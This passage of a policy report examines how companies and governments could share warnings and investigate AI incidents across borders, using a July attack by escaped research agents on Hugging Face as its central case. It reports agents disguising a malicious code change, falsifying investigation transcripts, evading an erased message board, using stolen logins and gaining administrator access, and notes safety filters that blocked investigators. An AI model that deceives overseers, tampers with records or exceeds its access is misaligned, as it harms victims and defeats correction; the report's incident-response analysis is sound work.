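Confidentiality is harder to guarantee in a small group. If one of the Forum's six members submits an anonymous report about an unusual model, the other five may well guess whose it is. The agreement restricts how they use the report, but an engineer who has read about a rival's weakness will still know about it. The best protection is to share less information, and a warning about a stolen password or a jailbreak usually needs only the technical details and advice on what to do.

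Free-riding is easier to spot in small groups, because everyone notices a member that reads warnings but never sends any. SAFE would go further and make reporting a condition of membership. Free-riding matters less for urgent warnings, since sending a warning to 600 companies takes about as much effort as sending it to six, and a company that contributes nothing still has customers who need protection.

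### Who is left out

The Forum's six members are all American companies or parts of them, and none is a small developer. The alliance is much broader. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists SpaceXAI, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab and many security companies among its first partners. Microsoft belongs to both groups. The July attack shows why the gap between the groups matters, since agents from OpenAI, a Forum member, attacked Hugging Face, an alliance member.

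The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies, and sharing more widely would be useful even if some material stays restricted. There is no obvious reason to keep a small developer from learning about a flaw in server software once a fix exists. Sharing a full list of working jailbreaks is riskier, because each new recipient could leak it.

Sharing with Chinese developers is hardest because American companies will not explain how they detect distillation to companies they suspect of doing it. But Chinese developers face some of the same problems with agents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* includes Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, among the developers that disclosed such incidents months after they happened. An exchange limited to repaired software flaws and ways in which agents escape from tests would reveal few commercial secrets.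 It could run through national CSIRTs if the companies do not want to deal with one another directly.

### Sharing in place of reporting

Private exchanges could also give companies an excuse to delay reporting incidents to governments. A developer might argue that it had already told its peers, or that SAFE's analysts should finish their work first. SAFE would let government agencies take part only as "non-controlling observers", and a company could use the confidential phase to prepare its public account before a regulator sees the evidence.

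The draft does not remove any legal duty, and the Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect existing regulatory obligations. For incidents that state law covers, New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines would usually expire before SAFE's four business days are up. The danger is greater for incidents that no law covers, because a confidential report to SAFE could be the only report anyone outside the company and its victim receives for a month.

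Governments can limit this risk by stating that a report to a private exchange never satisfies or postpones a legal duty. In return, they could promise not to use information from the exchange to punish the company that shared it, though they could still act on evidence they obtain elsewhere. Companies now get little reassurance of this kind. A new US council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure lacks its predecessor's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that companies had relied on those protections to talk candidly about their vulnerabilities.

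## Setting up channels between governments

A channel between governments is an agreed way for officials in one country to send urgent messages to officials in another. Companies can protect their own systems by warning one another about software flaws, but a foreign ministry that finds an AI agent in its network will want the other government to tell it whether this is an accident or an attack. States have used such channels for nuclear and naval crises since the 1960s. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents, and a group of states and companies promised early warning in a declaration they signed in Paris. Neither arrangement has public rules on who would contact whom, or about what.

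### What a working channel needs

Each side needs a point of contact that is staffed at night. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for about 35 hours because staff checked the inbox once a day. A duty desk is safer than a named official, who may be on holiday. It also makes sense to list both a technical office, such as the national CSIRT, and an office in the foreign ministry that can speak for the state.

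The two sides then have to agree on a trigger, the kind of event that obliges one to write to the other. It can be much simpler than the criteria for involving many countries. For example, a government could promise to write whenever an AI agent run from its territory enters a government system or critical infrastructure in the other country. Without a trigger, officials have to decide during a crisis whether a message would embarrass them. The other side can't interpret their silence, because it may mean that nothing happened or that they decided not to write.

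A fixed message format saves time and makes it harder to leave out awkward facts. Suppose OpenAI had told the US government about the Medicare intrusion on 11 August, the day it found the records, and officials had written to Australia that evening. The message below is invented, but its facts come from later accounts, and OpenAI may not have known all of them on the first day.

- Event: on 18 June an experimental AI model run by a US company entered a Services Australia statistics website.
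- Status: the task has ended. The company is checking whether the model left files on the server.
- Origin: a company's research task, with no involvement by the US government.
- Known: the model ran commands and retrieved internal files.
- Not known: whether it took credentials or personal data.
- Do now: cancel any credentials stored on the server and preserve its logs.
- Handling: you may pass this to the affected agency and your CSIRT. Please consult us before publishing.
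- Contact: duty desk and telephone number. Please acknowledge within one hour.

The "not known" line matters most here, because OpenAI's actual email gave a mistaken assurance about credentials.

Authentication means checking that a message really comes from the other government. The Services Australia inbox attracted hoaxes, and a hoax in a government channel could do much more damage. A criminal imitating the duty desk might ask a ministry to disconnect a healthy system or reveal its passwords. Digital signatures help, as does calling back on a number that the two sides exchanged in advance.

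The reply time should apply only to acknowledging the message, since a useful answer may take days. If the sender hears nothing within the hour, it tries the second contact. Rules on use settle what the recipient may do with the information. The recipient must always be free to use it to defend its own systems, but the two sides should agree beforehand on whether the recipient can also publish the message, pass it to prosecutors or give it to an intelligence service.

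Finally, someone has to test the channel. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchange test messages every hour. A channel for AI incidents doesn't need hourly tests, but monthly ones would let governments discover an address that no longer works before an emergency.

### The US–China channel

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian article from 24 Chasa, cites a Chinese radio report that called the exchange professional and constructive. China used the meeting to object to American restrictions on its AI industry. The talks produced no channel between the two governments. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed,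 according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24 reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then described a "protocol" meant mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The emphasis had changed by September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York before Xi's visit to the White House. The American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent explained that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (War on the Rocks, 2026).

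The agreement followed on 25 September, and the two governments described it differently. According to the American account, the countries will hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting, the countries could "continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits" and jointly prevent its misuse. In the passages War on the Rocks quotes, only the American text mentions a channel, but China's foreign ministry confirmed it the next day as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

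The ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" on the name but kept writing "artificial intelligence" itself. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also linked the dialogue to China's broader position that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. If the US term "super intelligence" comes to mean only the most advanced systems, an official in Washington might think that a break-in by an ordinary coding agent falls outside the channel, while an official in Beijing expects a message about it.

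On 10 November Bessent said that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He added that they expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue at their next meeting, on the sidelines of a Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

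They met there on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays both sides' accounts. Bessent told the television network CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. Neither account, as Rediff relays it, mentions the incident channel. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange promised for November or officials held separate talks.

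The open questions are much the same as in September, when Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what the notifications would contain. Neither government appears to have named the offices at each end of the channel, set a time limit for replies or announced a test of it.

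Experts interviewed by VOA disagree about the trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Medicare one would meet Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's. Triolo's seems better for a first warning, because nobody may know on the day of discovery how much harm an agent has done. Chan's could be the threshold for sending a message to ministers as well as technicians. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, wants both countries' leaders to hear quickly if an incident involves nuclear command systems.

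Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. This is an obstacle in the United States, because neither federal law nor the state laws clearly cover most break-ins by AI agents. Even with a working channel to Beijing, the White House could learn only from the press about an incident it should have raised.

The next opportunity for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Straits Times. Britain hopes to use the same summit to discuss common standards. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that the UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before Miami, and that prime minister Andy Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly. He hopes to conclude a "Manchester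 Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. An agreed definition of an incident would also help Washington and Beijing, though neither is obliged to adopt a British draft.

### Telling an accident from an attack

War on the Rocks classifies the US–China plan as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other so that neither starts a conflict by mistake. Such measures don't limit what either side can build, but they could help keep a country from mistaking an AI incident for an attack. If an American company's agent escaped a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese investigators would see commands coming from American servers and have good reason to suspect the US military. The US government could send a message giving the server addresses, saying that the company had stopped the test and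 asking whether the activity had ceased. That would offer investigators another explanation, which they could check in their own logs.

The Cold War record is encouraging up to a point. Channels between governments can clear up mistakes, but they have much less effect on deliberate acts. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement to reduce the risk of crises at sea. A 1987 agreement added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which began to handle cyber crises as well in 2013. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. The warning arrived, but Russia had no accident to explain because the interference was deliberate.

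China's record on emergency calls is worse. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American surveillance plane, and for hours the US ambassador could not get Chinese officials to answer his calls. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials may not pick up because they lack instructions from their leaders, don't want to reward the other side, or are still working out what happened. A written channel between duty desks reduces this problem, since an officer can acknowledge a message without taking a political position. Frequent use also helps, because officers who regularly exchange messages about harmless intrusions get into the habit of replying. Neither measure guarantees an answer when relations are at their worst.

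A more difficult objection is that a government could launch a real cyberattack, then use the channel to call it a company's accident and gain a few days. The recipient should therefore check every message and keep defending its network in the meantime. Governments still have some reason not to lie, because the victim will distrust their next message, and War on the Rocks notes that departures from agreed behavior can serve as an early warning. The article also warns that negotiating these measures may become an end in itself, which seems a real risk here. The two governments announced the channel in September and Bessent described it again in November, so the public may think it already works.

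Either side could also use questions about an incident to gather intelligence. If Chinese officials ask which log entry revealed an agent, they learn something about how American companies monitor their systems, and American officials can learn the same about Chinese companies by questioning Chinese victims. Triolo told VOA that the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A fixed format limits what each side reveals. The sender fills in the agreed fields, and the recipient acknowledges the message but has no duty to answer follow-up questions. Both sides lose some useful detail this way, but probably less than if fear of exposure kept them from using the channel.

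A warning can also reveal a weakness that the recipient could exploit. If, before a fix existed, the US had told China about the package-server flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July, it would have given China a way into every company that ran the same software. Usually the victim needs only the times of entry, the addresses and a list of credentials to cancel, not a description of the flaw. But sometimes the only useful advice is to disconnect a particular program, which reveals where the weakness is. In that case, the sender could reasonably give the software's maker a few hours to prepare a patch before sending the warning, unless the agent is still active in the victim's network.

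These objections are a better argument for a narrow channel than for no channel. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees some value in dialogue, though he thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. The measure is also easy to abandon. War on the Rocks gives the example of Russia, which announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

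### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron held a video call with about 50 participants. It ended with a declaration, the "Paris Call", which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the fullest list of signatories that names states, with nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

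The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six of the nine states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society organizations. Canada's page describes the list as still being updated, and the Dutch page went up a day later, so the three states probably joined after the first announcement. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Burnham's part in the call but does not mention a signature.

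Both lists lack some important names. Bessent took part in the call, but the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. No official EU representative was on the list of participants, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, although the EU has the only law in force that requires developers to report serious incidents across many countries. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were on opposite sides of the July attack, both signed.

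The third of the declaration's three commitments concerns incidents, and its wording gets weaker as it gets more specific. Policy makers, researchers and developers say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alert systems essential. For specific measures, they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents". The wording is weakest on a cooperation mechanism, where the signatories see value only in exploring whether one would help and what its scope could be.

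Still, the declaration's scope is broad. It covers messages between companies, between governments, and between companies and governments. It also covers "precursor signals" of serious harm, including near misses that US state laws leave out. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, who might reveal an intrusion that a company has kept quiet. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports the French presidency's view that this is the first declaration to gather commitments from AI companies to an internationally coordinated response. That view somewhat overstates the declaration's novelty, since the declaration itself cites safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

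The presidency's communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews (2026) observes, and neither does the declaration's full text. The declaration also names no office to receive alerts. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a center for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators and people to follow up. His point about people seems stronger than his point about regulators, since hotlines have worked without penalties but none has worked without staff.

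A related text already had wider support. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed, including those of Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. It urges governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious safety incidents and asks UN members to explore a new institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), but does not create either itself.

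### Institutes, questionnaires and contact lists

Three older arrangements have names that suggest they might already do this work. The first is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The institutes compare methods for testing models and run joint tests so that their results are roughly comparable. This work is useful preparation for an incident, because an institute that has studied a model's hacking ability can tell a CSIRT what to look for. But the network was built for research and has no public duty desk, trigger or deadline for urgent messages.

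Pairs of institutes also cooperate directly. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an agreement with Canada to exchange information on AI risks, tools and evaluations. A renewed partnership between Britain and Canada comes closer to an incident channel. *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, reports that it provides for sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US. Those five governments already have secure links and staff to monitor them, so the Medicare warning probably failed for some reason other than the lack of a channel between governments. An American official could have called Canberra the same day if anyone in the US government had known and seen a reason to call.

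The G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025, companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. One section covers how the company manages incidents, so a foreign government can learn in advance whether a developer claims to have an emergency procedure. The framework does not carry reports of actual incidents, even though it is called a reporting framework.

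The UN's directory of cyber contacts is the closest of the three to a real channel. UN members agreed to create it in 2023, it opened in May 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. Each can list a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and the UN's disarmament office periodically sends test messages to see who responds. Officials can use the directory to find the right contact in a country with which their own has no security partnership. But it only provides contact details, and no state has to send a warning through it or answer one. It is also unclear whether the directory covers dangerous failures that involve no computer intrusion, such as a model helping someone design a weapon.

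The table compares the arrangements that could carry a message. It omits the G7 framework.

| | US–China channel | Paris declaration | Network of institutes | UN directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of contact | Not announced | None named | Research contacts, no public duty desk | Diplomatic and technical |
| Trigger | "Serious" incidents, undefined | "Serious cyber and AI control incidents", undefined | None | Each state decides |
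| Message format | Not announced | None | None for incidents | Optional template |
| Authentication | Not announced | None | None public | Restricted access to the contact list |
| Reply time | Not announced | None | None | None |
| Rules on use | Not announced | None | None public | Left to the states involved |
| Tests | Not announced | None | Of models, not of messages | Periodic test messages |

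Combining existing arrangements would be the quickest improvement. The US and China could each designate a contact desk, use the UN template as a first draft of their message format, and agree on what triggers a message and how soon the other side must reply. The Paris signatories could do the same before deciding whether they need a new mechanism. Technical staff from the institutes would then interpret the messages, as Triolo also suggested for the US–China channel.

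### States with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that develops frontier AI, but all of them have websites that an agent can break into. The Medicare agent, for example, was looking for statistics and went to a site that had them. Such countries can be victims without having an incident of their own to disclose, so they have little to trade in a bilateral deal. Australia is one of these countries, but it has close allies and an AI safety institute, while many of the others have neither.

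Kenya belongs to the network of institutes, and its leader endorsed the September call. But if an AI agent from an American or Chinese laboratory entered a tax database in Nairobi, the US–China channel would not oblige either government to tell Kenya. Kenya is outside the Five Eyes and is not on the published lists for Paris. Its best hope of being told would be a foreign official willing to use Kenya's technical contact in the UN directory, if it has listed one. Sierra Leone did sign in Paris, but signing has not yet given it an office to contact.

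A bilateral channel can make things worse for a third country. The United States and China might settle an incident privately and never tell Kenya that the same agent had also broken into systems there. They could prevent this by adding one sentence to their agreement, committing whichever government learns of an intrusion to warn any other country it affects. The warning would need to include only the times, the addresses and advice on what to disconnect, not everything the two governments tell each other.

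Receiving a warning costs little compared with testing frontier models. It requires a staffed desk, a working phone number and someone who can reach a system administrator at night. Understanding the warning may require more, because a small CSIRT may never have seen an AI agent's logs. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham has offered other countries access to the British institute's expertise. For a small state, the most useful form of that offer would be a phone number its CSIRT can call during an incident.

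These countries also need a way to ask questions. A ministry in a small state could easily be in the same position as Hugging Face in July, with traces of an intruder it cannot identify. Unlike Hugging Face, it may not be well known enough for a developer to return its call. The lists that New York and Illinois plan to publish would not include developers' contact details. The US and China could each run a desk where any government can send the times and addresses of a suspicious intrusion and ask whether any of that country's developers recognizes them.

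## Containing and investigating an incident across borders

A government that has received a warning about an AI agent must still get the agent stopped and find out what it did. Responders follow roughly the same steps as in any computer break-in. They confirm the incident, stop the activity, warn those affected, preserve evidence, find the cause, repair the damage, restore services and publish lessons. These steps overlap. With a frontier AI system, most of them depend on a company that may be in another country.

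### From confirmation to lessons

A victim usually needs the developer or the hosting company to confirm whose agent broke in. An escaped agent and a foreign intelligence service can leave much the same traces, such as stolen logins, rented servers and copied files. Signs of deception don't show which of them was responsible, because agents can deceive too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood Research report on the July attack, describes an agent that gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, argues that OpenAI could have stayed silent and let the attack pass as the work of an unknown intruder. That might not have worked for long, since Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, but a smaller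 victim could easily have missed it.

A victim can block the agent from its own network, but this protects nobody else. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but OpenAI says they went on to compromise more of its own systems until 19 July. Only the developer or the host can stop the agent itself, which means stopping every copy. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and they could pass work to one another. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, says that the company erased an internal message board in early July and its agents found another way to communicate three days later. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that the agents also used exposed logins at four or more outside services. Those services may need to act too, and each may be in a different country.

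A foreign victim can ask a developer to stop an agent but cannot force the developer to comply. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. The power would cover systems that the department considers capable of catastrophic harm, so a hospital abroad that an agent had harmed would have to persuade American officials that its case qualifies. A shutdown order to the developer would not stop a thief who is running stolen weights, and nobody can recall copies that have already spread.

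The developer's logs may show who else needs a warning, including companies whose services the agent merely passed through, which are easy to overlook. Wijk and colleagues leave out the names of some third-party services because nobody had publicly connected them with the attack. That is fair to those companies, but readers cannot check whether all of them got a warning.

Responders should copy the logs to a place the agent cannot reach before restarting or wiping anything. In July, agents falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, and automatic resets erased other parts. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, after the agents had gained administrator-level access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

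To find the cause, investigators need records from both the source and the target of the intrusion. Stone writes that the AI companies hold almost all the evidence a victim needs, which gives them great power over the response. Investigators also need an AI model that will help them read the logs. The safety filters on OpenAI's model hindered METR's work until OpenAI switched them off for the team. Anthropic's filters had similarly hindered Hugging Face. A national CSIRT would benefit from arranging access without such filters in advance.

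The victim does most of the repair, though it may need a list of stolen credentials from the developer and a patch from a software company. The victim may also bear the cost. Stone asked Australian officials how much staff time the Medicare intrusion had taken, and nobody could tell him. Restoring services is especially hard for hospitals and power companies. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, point out that these operators must run continuously, have little time for testing and often don't know whether they or their vendor should act. A hospital's nurses must work from paper until it reconnects a system, but reconnecting too early may let the agent back in.

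Lessons from an incident are usually the last thing to be made public, if they are made public at all. After the July attack, Rep. Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. The problem is not limited to OpenAI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh and based on public information, found particularly clear gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents and exchanging information across borders.

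### How national response teams cooperate

When a CSIRT traces an attack to servers abroad, it normally asks the CSIRT there to contact the hosting company. It sends times, addresses and samples of harmful code, and its counterpart may identify other victims or suggest a way to block the attack. This can happen within hours because neither side needs a treaty or a judge's approval.

Many of these teams know each other through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association founded in 1990. It has more than 800 member teams from over 100 countries, including national CSIRTs, companies and universities. Existing members vouch for new ones, which gives teams some reason to trust a message from a member they don't know. FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol that sharing centers use.

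FIRST does not run responses and cannot make a member reply. Most CSIRTs have little power to compel a hosting company to act. Politics also limits membership in FIRST, which suspended Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. A CSIRT that needs help from either country has to go outside FIRST.

AI agents make containment harder. A CSIRT can ask a host to disconnect a server by giving its address, but the server may be running thousands of agents for one customer, most of them harmless, and the host may not know which one to stop. The CSIRT therefore also needs help from the developer's security team, and FIRST would be a sensible place to find that team if frontier developers made sure their teams joined.

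### Getting evidence from abroad

Police need a more formal route if they want records they can use in court. The main one is the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime that more than 75 countries have joined. Each country must keep a contact point available around the clock. If police in one country ask, the contact point in another can have a company preserve data for at least 60 days, before anyone has decided whether to hand it over. If the records show that the traffic passed through a provider in another country, the contact point must quickly disclose enough to trace the route.

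Obtaining the contents takes much longer. The convention's committee found in 2014 that formal requests for legal assistance usually took six to 24 months. China, Russia and India have not joined the convention. The EU has a faster system for its members. Since August 2026, prosecutors in most EU countries have been able to order a service provider in another EU country to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

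The UN cybercrime convention could bring in more countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states including China and Russia signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It has its own round-the-clock network and lets states request electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. It takes effect only after 40 states ratify it. Human rights groups object that governments could use it to pursue journalists and security researchers, so states will probably refuse some requests.

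All of these arrangements serve criminal investigations, which seriously limits their use for AI incidents. The Budapest Convention's offense of illegal access requires intent. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital and no person intended it, a prosecutor may have no crime to investigate and therefore no right to the evidence. Police can still ask for preservation while they don't know who was responsible, so an early request is worthwhile. Once everyone accepts that the intrusion was an accident, the victim's country has to rely on the developer's goodwill or on a regulator in the developer's country to get the evidence. A law requiring developers to preserve their logs whenever a foreign CSIRT reports an intrusion would solve part of this problem, because it would not depend on proof of a crime.

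### The outside investigation of the July attack

OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July, eight days after it admitted its part in the attack. Three people did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, in early and mid-August, because the records they first received were incomplete. They spent six days there in total and published on 26 August. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use its models for free, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

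Their access improved with each visit. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, with the agents' unedited reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent behind each one. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

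Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. The formal period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, so the complaint is largely fair. The agreement limited the team to seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators could not check:

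- whether OpenAI's safeguards and later repairs were adequate
- how far the agents had compromised the systems they entered
- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack other targets
- how the main model would behave in a new test, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack
- whether the claims in OpenAI's own report were correct, since they did not see it before publication.

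The deactivated model accounted for about 95% of the agents. Taking it out of use was a sensible way to contain it, but the investigators could no longer reproduce its behavior under controlled conditions. Keeping a secure copy for authorized testing would have allowed both containment and investigation.

The investigators also could not have read most of the material themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran the other 5% or so of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that the team sometimes missed for a while, and the team could not rule out that the agents had lied. A model from a different developer would have been safer, at least for a second check.

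OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators were allowed to say whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said it had not, apart from what the report notes. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the worry that a harsh report might stop companies from inviting outsiders in future. Investigators who depend on such invitations are also in a weak position to demand records.

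### A standing investigator

In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Common Dreams reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, also called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies.

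Congress has proposals for something similar. Under a bill by Senator Edward Markey, a five-member board could subpoena evidence about major cyber incidents and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would also collect anonymous reports of near misses but would not regulate companies. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported bipartisan support for a review board in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

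The United States has tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and could not compel evidence. The board still published a severe report on a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft after a seven-month review, so voluntary cooperation can produce a frank account, at least when a company would look bad for refusing. But the government dismissed the board's members in January 2025. A government that can do this partway through an investigation can prevent a frank account, so an independent investigator needs protected terms of office as well as subpoena power.

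*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) goes further than Markey. It proposes an agency that would learn of an incident within 24 hours, coordinate emergency containment, examine the AI system and order every relevant developer to fix its procedures. However, the proposal concerns systems already released to the public. The main model in the July attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a similar law would need a wider scope to cover such models.

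As a private alternative, Anthropic has given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access close to that of its own staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block their reports and may ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. Researchers who already know a company's systems could begin work on the day of an incident. On an earlier project, METR analyzed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Embedded researchers are a good source of early evidence, but they work at one company with that company's consent and have no obligations to a foreign victim.

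A national board investigating an AI incident would have limited powers abroad. An American board might not be able to subpoena logs held by a host in another country, and the victim's government would have no right to question witnesses in the United States. Aviation treaties address this problem by giving other affected countries a role in the investigation. An AI board could at least invite an investigator from the victim's country and share its evidence with them before the final report.

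### A hypothetical case: 72 hours at a hospital

Suppose a company in country A runs a research agent on rented servers in country B, and the agent enters a hospital network in country C. All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention and have CSIRTs in FIRST, so this is a fairly favorable case. The events and times are invented to show how delays build up, not to estimate how long real responses take.

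| Hour | What happens | What costs time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On Friday evening in C, the agent enters the hospital's pharmacy system while looking for drug prices. | |
| 5 | Night staff notice that the system is slow. The engineer on call suspects a criminal gang. | An accident looks like an ordinary attack. |
| 7 | The hospital disconnects the pharmacy system, switches to paper and calls C's CSIRT. | |
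| 9 | The CSIRT traces the traffic to a host in B and contacts B's CSIRT. Police in C ask B to preserve the host's logs. | |
| 10 | B's CSIRT reaches the host, which refuses to name or suspend its customer without a court order. | B's CSIRT has no legal power to order a short suspension. |
| 12 | The host preserves the logs and forwards a warning to the developer's general support address. | The host has no emergency contact for the developer. |
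| 20 | A second copy of the agent, on another host's servers, enters the appointment system. Officials in C begin to suspect a foreign state. | Nobody able to stop the agents knows about the intrusion. |
| 31 | A support worker at the developer reads the warning and looks for the security team. | The message has waited 19 hours. |
| 34 | The developer finds and stops three copies of the agent. | |
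| 36 | The developer tells A's regulator but waits for legal advice before contacting the hospital. | It has no duty to warn the victim. |
| 50 | The regulator finds the right office in C and passes on the report, with a list of stolen credentials. | A has no listed contact for C, which costs 14 hours. |
| 52 | The hospital cancels the credentials and starts checking both systems. | |
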